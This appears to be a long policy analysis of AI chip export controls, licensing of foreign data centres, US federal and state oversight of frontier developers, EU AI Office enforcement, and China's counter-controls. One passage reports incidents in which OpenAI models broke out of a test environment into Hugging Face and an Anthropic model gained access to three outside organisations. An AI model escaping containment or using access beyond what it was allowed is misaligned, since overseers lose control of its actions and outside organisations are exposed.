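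The company could try moving the Singapore customer's 200 chips to a second site in Rayong. Morrison Foerster explains that this fails if the two sites are "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single system. It would have to run the sites separately, which might cost more than turning the customer away. If the Singapore customer wanted the chips only to recommend shoes to online shoppers, the exemption for recommender systems could apply.

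The table takes the cautious reading and adds up the compute of all customers that count toward the limit. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as compute supplied to "companies", but Wiley describes it as compute supplied to "an entity". If BIS applied the limit to each customer separately, neither the 600 chips nor the 200 would exceed it. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold and the method of adding up compute in their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027.

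If the company had already been supplying more than the limit when BIS published the rule, it could have continued for a time. Operators in that position have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

This all depends on records that the Thai company keeps. Those records could show 700 chips rented to a Chinese customer who actually has access to 900. An officer who counted the servers would find all 2,000, and a ping would correctly place them in Thailand. To find the violation, BIS would need the customer contracts and the logs of computing jobs, or a tip from someone inside the company.

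#### The five countries and their American neighbours

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate from the 12,000,000 TPP limit. A local company that plans to serve only local schools still needs a licence for its covered chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The requirement also affects local chip designers. BIS tells factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country where AI chip imports require a US licence. A start-up in Singapore could therefore have more trouble getting its design made.

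The exclusion for American-headquartered companies in the five countries applies only if they are the final recipient or the end user of the chips. Whoever exports the chips, reexports them or transfers them within the country must report the transaction. If an American cloud company opened a data centre next to the Thai one, BIS would learn about the chips from the supplier's report, but it would have no licence application to review, refuse or attach conditions to.

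The exclusion does not appear to cover remote access. It is part of the licence requirement for the five countries, while the limit on compute for Chinese companies applies worldwide. An American operator near Bangkok that wanted to rent 800 H200s to the same two Chinese-owned customers would also need a licence. But the rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so chips that stay in Virginia do not seem to trigger it.

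As with the Chip Security Act, there is good reason to treat American companies differently, because American prosecutors can reach them more easily. Misconduct by a subsidiary in Thailand would also put a much larger parent's reputation and supplies at risk. But the charges against Super Micro's co-founder suggest that an American headquarters is a weak guarantee of honesty. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage, because they can order chips while a Thai competitor waits for a decision from Washington.

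### Disclosure on terms that one side can change

The argument for licensing is that it makes buyers disclose a lot. Applicants for H200s must reveal their remote users, screening methods and site security, which BIS could otherwise learn only through intelligence work or a very thorough visit. BIS gets this information before the chips ship, when a refusal still takes no effort to enforce. Applicants also have some reason to be truthful, since a false statement voids the licence and a company caught lying may never get another.

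Buyers who accept these conditions get access to valuable chips. G42 and Humain can buy chips that BIS does not allow into China, and Chinese companies can now buy H200s, which BIS used to refuse by default. An honest buyer may reasonably agree to hand over a customer list to get a working data centre.

The buyer cannot hold the United States to its side of the arrangement. Our hypothetical Thai company might have started planning in January 2025, just after BIS published worldwide quotas. BIS dropped the quotas in May, and for the next year and a half local companies in Thailand needed no special licence for ordinary purchases. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that required one, and the rule took effect three days later.

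BIS invited comments only after the rule was in force. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that issuing it as an "interim final" rule let the department skip much of the normal process. Other parts of the government had written the rule, which surprised even specialists. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

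The new rule may also affect past rentals. Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies could point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, but Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. Data centres that followed the published opinions may need legal advice on whether BIS still considers their past conduct lawful.

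Defenders of licensing can fairly answer that the terms sometimes change in the buyer's favour. The H200 rule loosened the controls on China, as did the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), which paused a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. A promise never to change the terms would also have left open a gap in American rules, which covered only physical chips. Chinese companies turned to rented chips partly because of that gap.

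States can also withdraw from treaties, but the other side is then normally released from its own obligations. A buyer that loses its licence cannot take back the customer list it has already handed over, and it may no longer be able to replace the chips its data centre was built around. Licences can give the United States transparency about foreign computing power, but they are a poor way to reassure others about what the United States will do next.

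The licence conditions do not give host governments the information they need to help with enforcement. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported on 1 December that Malaysia had asked Washington for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of the customers. Malaysia could face import restrictions if Washington decides that it tolerates evasion. For new shipments, BIS should soon have most of the names from licence applications and suppliers' reports on American-owned data centres.

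## Rules for computing power inside the United States

No federal rule gives BIS a list of the companies that own advanced AI chips in Virginia, although the government began work on a similar rule in 2023 and 2024. Several authorities, one of them foreign, oversee American AI companies, but they focus on AI models and safety procedures much more than on chips.

### The reporting duties of 2023 and 2024

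In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing the most powerful models would describe their training, security and safety test results. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster (a group of machines wired together to work on one job) would report its existence, location and total computing power.

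The order set initial thresholds to apply until the department could write its own. The order covered a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It covered a cluster if the cluster was in one data centre, could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

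In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. BIS kept the two main figures but raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Every quarter, companies would report their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then send them questions.

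These thresholds were high. An owner would have had to report a cluster only if it contained roughly 100,000 H200s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, those chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The cluster threshold was more than a hundred times the limit that BIS now places on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies, though the two numbers serve different purposes.

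An owner could also stay under the cluster threshold by dividing its chips among unconnected sites. A company with 60,000 H200s at each of three such sites would have 180,000 chips and no reportable cluster. It would still have to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

BIS would still have learned a good deal. A cluster's total computing power and chip type are enough to estimate how many chips it has, and the 2023 order also asked for its location. The reports on training runs would have shown some of what a cluster was used for, but not what it was doing the rest of the time. Only the US government would have seen this information. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* names the Defense Production Act as part of the legal basis, which generally bars officials from publishing what companies submit in confidence.

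President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). BIS had not finished its rule, so companies never had to file quarterly reports under it. The new administration saw the Biden requirements as bureaucratic constraints on innovation. Another argument against the reports was that a single federal file on the country's largest AI clusters would have been an attractive target for spies.

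### Federal testing by agreement

Federal officials now learn about frontier AI mainly by testing models, usually with the developer's consent. CAISI, a testing centre within the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the AI Action Plan and instructions from the Commerce Secretary. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do if someone got around its refusals.

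A tester can learn all this without knowing how many chips trained the model or where they are. The work NIST announced consists of evaluations and research, with no inventory of hardware. Outsiders see little of the results, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

In June 2026 President Trump created another voluntary route. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs signals intelligence, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order states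 that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary system could miss risks because a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises how little of the process the public can see. The law firm Ropes & Gray, however, thinks companies could come to feel obliged to accept the reviews (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

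On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration compelled Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. It objected that the directive did not specify the national security concerns, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government did not publish the directive.

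This episode shows that export controls can affect American AI companies at home. The Commerce Department restricted a service running inside the United States because foreigners were using it. But the directive only limited who could use two models. It did not require Anthropic to declare its chips, and it gave other governments no information about them.

### State laws on frontier developers

Several states have made some duties compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold from the rescinded federal order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers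 must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

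In Massachusetts, the state Senate has voted to make developers of the most capable models submit them to outside testing for catastrophic risk, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree. State rules can also matter elsewhere, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's decisions about how to apply its law to affect AI governance in other countries.

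Anyone, including officials in Beijing, can read the published frameworks. A company covered by the California law in effect admits that it has crossed 10²⁶ operations or is on its way, but it does not have to declare how many chips it used or where they were. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to California officials, and the state's public-records law does not entitle outsiders to them. New York's incident reports also go to the state. The auditors in Illinois may see much more than the public does, but their job is to examine a developer's safety practices, not to inventory its data centres.

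These laws also apply to developers, who may not own the chips they use. A cloud company that rented out all of its 300,000 advanced chips in Virginia and never trained a frontier model itself would have no duties under SB 53.

### What the European Union can examine

American AI companies already have to answer to one foreign authority, the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

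The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering chips than the American rules do. It requires developers, except those of some open-source models, to document how much computation they used to train a model and how long the training took, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. An official can use these two figures to estimate how many chips were used. Suppose a company used 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, on H200s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. It would have needed about 32,500 chips, or about 43,000 if they ran at 30 per cent. The official would still not know where the chips were or how many others the company owned.

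Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the EU's AI Office its first test. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests under the law covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

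By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so, perhaps in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The proceedings may face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. If they are right, the AI Office can question a company about a model that Europeans use but has much weaker authority over a model still in the laboratory. Another government would probably care more about the laboratory model.

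Even a successful investigation would be very different from an inspection of American compute, because an EU official can ask OpenAI how it contains its models but has no right to enter a data centre in Virginia and count servers. Like the United States with chip buyers, the EU gets its leverage by controlling something companies want, in this case access to European customers. A company that trained a model in Texas purely for its own use there might have no obligations to the EU. The US government has made no promise to the EU about American compute that the AI Office could verify.

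### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

The most ambitious industry proposal for domestic oversight comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a federal law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. He had earlier proposed giving the embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

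An embedded evaluator with an employee's access might be able to see which training jobs had run, for how long and on how many chips. No other check in the United States offers outsiders comparable information about compute. The terms of that access would determine whether the evaluator may look at those records and whom they may tell.

Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. He wants the United States to maintain its export controls while seeking some coordination with China on safety, so he would add checks at home and keep the one-way checks abroad.

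The White House has not taken up the idea of a law. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture". He meant that leading companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. The wider reaction outside Anthropic has also been unenthusiastic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

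The administration prefers pledges, and in September 2026 it signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei viewed the accord more favorably and wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

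The government has since made further requests. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies. By the end of the month each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

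Nvidia has signed, and the published deadlines set the same requirements for it as for everyone else: an auditor, a safety team and a board review. They do not require sales figures, even though the company knows roughly how many chips it has sold to American customers.

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on it without finding out how much each company was using. The draft has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take effect only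 after 18 months.

### Could another state check the records?

Suppose again that the United States and China had agreed never to use more than 100,000 advanced chips to train a single model, and China asked for evidence that American companies were complying. The most useful documents would be the cluster reports that BIS never collected. The reporting threshold happened to be about 100,000 H200s, so the reports would have identified many of the sites worth asking about. China would still have needed permission to see the confidential reports and a way to look for undeclared clusters.

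The existing records would help less. California's safety frameworks are public but do not include chip counts. CAISI's testers could confirm that a model is very capable, but capability is a poor guide to the number of chips, because a better training method can produce the same result with fewer. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the new federal benchmark, which is classified, with the EU's public criteria for categorizing AI systems. A Chinese official can read the EU's criteria and dispute how Brussels applies them, but would have to trust the NSA about the American benchmark.

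Auditors and embedded evaluators could eventually give the United States a better record. If they examined training logs every month, the record would begin before any dispute and would be hard for companies to rewrite afterwards. Companies would also get used to having outsiders on site. However, China would have had no part in choosing the evaluators and might well suspect that a company had shown them only some of its clusters. It would want to compare the logs with chip deliveries and electricity use, or send its own evaluators.

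In the meantime, China can roughly estimate the size of large American data centres from satellite images and from what American companies say they are spending on them. It cannot tell from this evidence whether the chips inside are training one enormous model or answering millions of customers' questions.

The US government can subpoena records or get a search warrant for a data centre in Virginia when it has legal grounds, so it needs routine checks less at home. These powers don't help a foreign government that wants the same information.

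The difference in routine duties is clearest between the Thai company outside Bangkok and an American company in Virginia that also buys 2,000 H200s and rents them to customers. Neither trains frontier models, so the state laws on developers do not apply to the American company.

| | Thai company near Bangkok | American company in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | The supplier needs a BIS licence | No export licence for chips already in the United States |
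| Disclosing customers | Describes its planned customers in the licence application | No matching application |
| Renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China | Needs a licence | The November 2026 rule does not appear to apply |
| Proving where the chips are | Could become compulsory by the end of 2027 under the Chip Security Act | Outside the act while the chips stay in the United States |
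| Visits by officials | BIS may ask to see the chips, and a refusal puts future supplies at risk | No routine end-use checks, but agents can investigate suspected violations |
| Selling the chips to a neighbour | May need a BIS licence, even within Thailand | No export licence for an ordinary sale within the United States |
| Reporting total computing power | BIS learns the size of the order from the licence application | No federal duty, and the 2024 proposal would have applied only from about 100,000 H200s in one cluster |
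| Checks by a foreign government on the chips | Yes, by the United States | None |

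## China's response to one-way checks

On 31 July 2025, eight days after the White House asked agencies to explore location checks, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about tracking. It alleged security risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, which Washington had stopped restricting only that month. Since then, Chinese authorities have steered buyers towards domestic chips, and the commerce ministry has written export controls modelled partly on the American system.

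### What the regulator alleged about the H20

The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two grounds for the summons. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) summarised this as a claim that the H20 had a backdoor because it contained such technology.

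Neither the bill to require location features nor the claim that Nvidia's technology is mature is evidence about the H20. If anything, the bill suggests that its sponsors thought exported chips were not yet using such features. Nvidia could have mature technology without having put it in this chip. The regulator's statement included no test results. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed only what would follow if the chips "really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

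Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one remote access or control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that had built-in government access and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia knows its chips better than any outsider, but it also wanted to sell them, and a buyer can't confirm the denial without studying the design.

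The dispute often merged three functions that would affect a buyer very differently. Suppose a data centre in Hangzhou has 1,000 H20s:

- With a location reply, someone outside learns roughly where each chip is, and the owner can prevent this by disconnecting it.
- With a remote shutdown function, someone outside can stop the chips or slow them down. A mistaken or hostile command could halt all 1,000 in the middle of a training run.
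- With a backdoor, someone can get around the chip's security without the owner knowing, and might be able to copy data or model weights.

The public evidence is stronger for location reporting than for a shutdown function or a backdoor. Location reporting has been demonstrated on the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20, so an H20 could probably do it too with suitable software. But nobody has publicly shown that the H20s sold to China were reporting their location, or that they had a shutdown function or a backdoor.

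American proposals made it easier to confuse location checks with remote shutdown, since some researchers who wanted the checks had also discussed disabling chips that failed them. In an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade scholar at Beijing's University of International Business and Economics, wrote that the original Chip Security Act would require remote shutdown within a year. The bill instead required an assessment of better security mechanisms after a year. That assessment might have covered a shutdown function, but the bill did not mandate one.

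The summons was also a foreign check on an American company. The regulator wanted to know what an American product could do and demanded documents from its maker, with access to the Chinese market as leverage. It did not claim any right to inspect chips in the United States.

### Hidden trackers in server shipments

Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China (Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro.

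In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and in the servers. Reuters's sources said that BIS is typically involved in such tracking, and that the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may take part. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had placed trackers in shipments. Dell said it knew of no such government initiative, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

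Nvidia's denials may all be true, because a tracker taped inside a server is not evidence about the chip's design. There is also a good case for using hidden trackers. American investigators have used trackers for decades to follow other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, and a smuggler who knew about a tracker would remove it.

However, covert tracking makes it harder to trust a declared location check. Suppose an American official tells the data centre in Hangzhou that its new software will send only a signature and a timestamp. Engineers there could read the code and agree, but they would still have reason to open the servers and look for hidden trackers. One of Reuters's sources had seen pictures of resellers doing this. The engineers could find a device the size of a smartphone, but a function hidden in a chip's circuits would be much harder to find.

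To get a rival to accept declared checks, a government might have to promise not to hide other devices in the same equipment. American investigators would probably resist that promise, because hidden trackers help them build criminal cases.

### Limits on buying Nvidia chips

The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs estimated that a company would likely be fined no more than 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, which would not trouble Nvidia. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the same regulator failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in such a review in less than two months. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of them.

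Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had advised people in sensitive posts to consider domestic chips and operating systems. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported government guidance that new data centres receiving state money should use only domestic AI chips.

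China had economic as well as security motives. Cui thinks Beijing's attitude changed between July and August 2025, from hoping that Washington would relax its controls to emphasising chip security and protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given Beijing reason to change by publicly describing the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth in China. In August, John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed selling China chips only slightly better than its own best ones, while keeping its total computing power below a tenth of America's. Even a Chinese official with no worries about backdoors could see these statements as a reason to buy from Huawei.

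The supply of chips from domestic designers is hard to estimate. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but that estimate is now well over a year old. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a rough upper limit on the domestic share of China's computing power. If the 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China were about a third of the country's computing power at the end of 2025, the other two-thirds came to about 1.3 million. That remainder includes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully, so the domestic share must have been smaller.

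Chinese companies still want American chips, as smuggling and overseas rentals show. Beijing has not blocked the chips completely, since H200 deliveries had begun by July 2026. But the United States cannot use licences or location checks to control the Huawei chips that replace Nvidia ones.

### The rare-earth rule of October 2025

China's strongest response to American export controls has been to restrict the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and in some chipmaking materials. On 9 October 2025, China's commerce ministry issued a rule that applied to goods made in other countries. It was the first time China had used export controls this way, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025).

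MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain items to any place outside mainland China. (MOFCOM is the commerce ministry's usual abbreviation.) The rule covered magnet materials, parts containing them, and the metal targets that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. An item needed a permit if:

- Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value
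- its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology abroad
- it came from China in the first place

For example, a Vietnamese company might sell a $200 motor module containing 30 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. That is 0.15 per cent of the price, which is above China's threshold, so the company would need Beijing's permission to ship the module to Texas. Under the usual American threshold of 25 per cent, US law would apply on that ground only if the module contained at least $50 worth of controlled American parts.

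The end-use terms also resembled American ones. The ministry would in principle refuse permits for military users, for weapons of mass destruction, and for companies on its export-control lists and subsidiaries at least half owned by them. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or AI with potential military uses. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration stating the Chinese rare-earth content and the duty to get a permit, much as American licence holders must pass their licence conditions on to the end user.

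The rule would have given Beijing information about American industry that it otherwise lacks. If a Japanese company wanted to send a target containing Chinese yttrium to a chip factory in Arizona, it would have had to tell Chinese officials who was buying the target and what kind of chip it was for. The factory's owner would have had little choice but to disclose this, because it would lose the material without a permit. But the notice did not provide for Chinese officers to visit the factory.

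#### Whether it was retaliation or escalation

MOFCOM presented the October measures as a response to diversion and to an American rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The rule, which BIS issued on 29 September, extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its lists. Cui calls China's response reciprocal. He notes that China controlled just over 900 items and had listed 82 foreign entities, while the United States controlled more than 3,000 items and had listed about 1,100 entities in mainland China alone. He also cites Paul Triolo, an American technology-policy analyst, who observed that the United States had taken most of the same steps years earlier.

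Rush Doshi, of the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the Chinese rule as an escalation. He argued that an equivalent American rule would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of any chip made with US technology. Cui answered that treating all countries alike is less discriminatory than the American practice of sorting them into groups, and that Washington would be unlikely to prefer a Chinese list with the United States at the bottom.

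Both men have a point because they are measuring different things. China's rule covered far fewer products than American law does, but for those products it applied to every destination and to tiny amounts of Chinese material. A senior American official complained that China could not have drafted such complex rules in two weeks. Cui agrees that the preparation took years. China's 2020 export-control law allowed for action against foreign violators, and regulations in force since December 2024 let the ministry apply its controls to foreign-made goods. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* notes that the Chinese ministry "may" require foreigners to comply, whereas the American rules apply automatically.

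### A suspension for a suspension

After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year and China agreed to suspend its October measures for the same period, according to a Chinese statement quoted in JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*. China's suspension began on 7 November 2025, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). The parts of Notice 61 that covered foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December, so foreign manufacturers never had to follow them.

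A year later, China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the governments negotiated a longer trade deal (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Global Trade Alert's *China* lists 11 January as the new starting date for Notice 61. On 24 November the ministry also renewed its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the renewal "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China kept its ban on sales to American military users.

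China has continued to build up its enforcement system despite the pauses. In June 2026 the ministry expanded the arrangements for reporting violations of its controls on strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

### The October 2026 draft on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of exports that are banned or need permission. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would also restrict exports of design technology for some advanced AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

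According to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong 2026), China would restrict a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold for training operations. For agents, one trigger would be the ability to use at least 200 outside tools, combined with high success rates. Models trained on what China classes as core national data could not leave the country at all.

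The exemptions are wide. Foreigners may keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls do not cover technology that a developer has already published. Rong gives the examples of Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0, which both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The published version of Kimi K3 would be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu keeps closed, would not. In CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), the ministry also promises almost immediate licences for open-source releases and for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad.

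Beijing seems most concerned about losing control of a technology or the company that owns it. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus ended the deal in August.

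While the ministry considers comments on the draft, exporters must already register before they sell a listed technology, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to an account linked to China's state broadcaster (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the same account assured companies they could carry on business as usual.

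The catalogue does not reach as far as the rare-earth rule or the American chip controls, because it applies when technology leaves China or comes under foreign control. China also does not restrict remote use, whereas the United States now limits how much computing power foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies.

| | American AI chip controls | China's rare-earth rule (2025) | China's AI technology draft (2026) |
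|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods | Covered if they use specified American technology or enough American parts | Covered from 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth content, or if made with Chinese rare-earth technology | Not the target of the draft |
| Remote use | Needs a licence above a set amount for Chinese companies | Does not apply | Exempt |
| End-use information | In licence applications | In permit applications | In the registration form |
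| Visits to foreign users | BIS end-use checks | None in the notice | None in the announcement |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Registration in force while the list is a draft |

### Bargaining material or two one-way systems

Chinese controls have given Washington a reason to negotiate. Cui thinks the June 2025 London talks were probably the first at which the United States responded to Chinese complaints about its export controls, which it had always treated as a national security matter not open to bargaining. China agreed to process applications for rare earths, and the United States agreed to remove some of its restrictions. The November exchange followed the same pattern. These exchanges suggest that a country is more likely to get a response if it can cut off something the other side needs than if it only protests.

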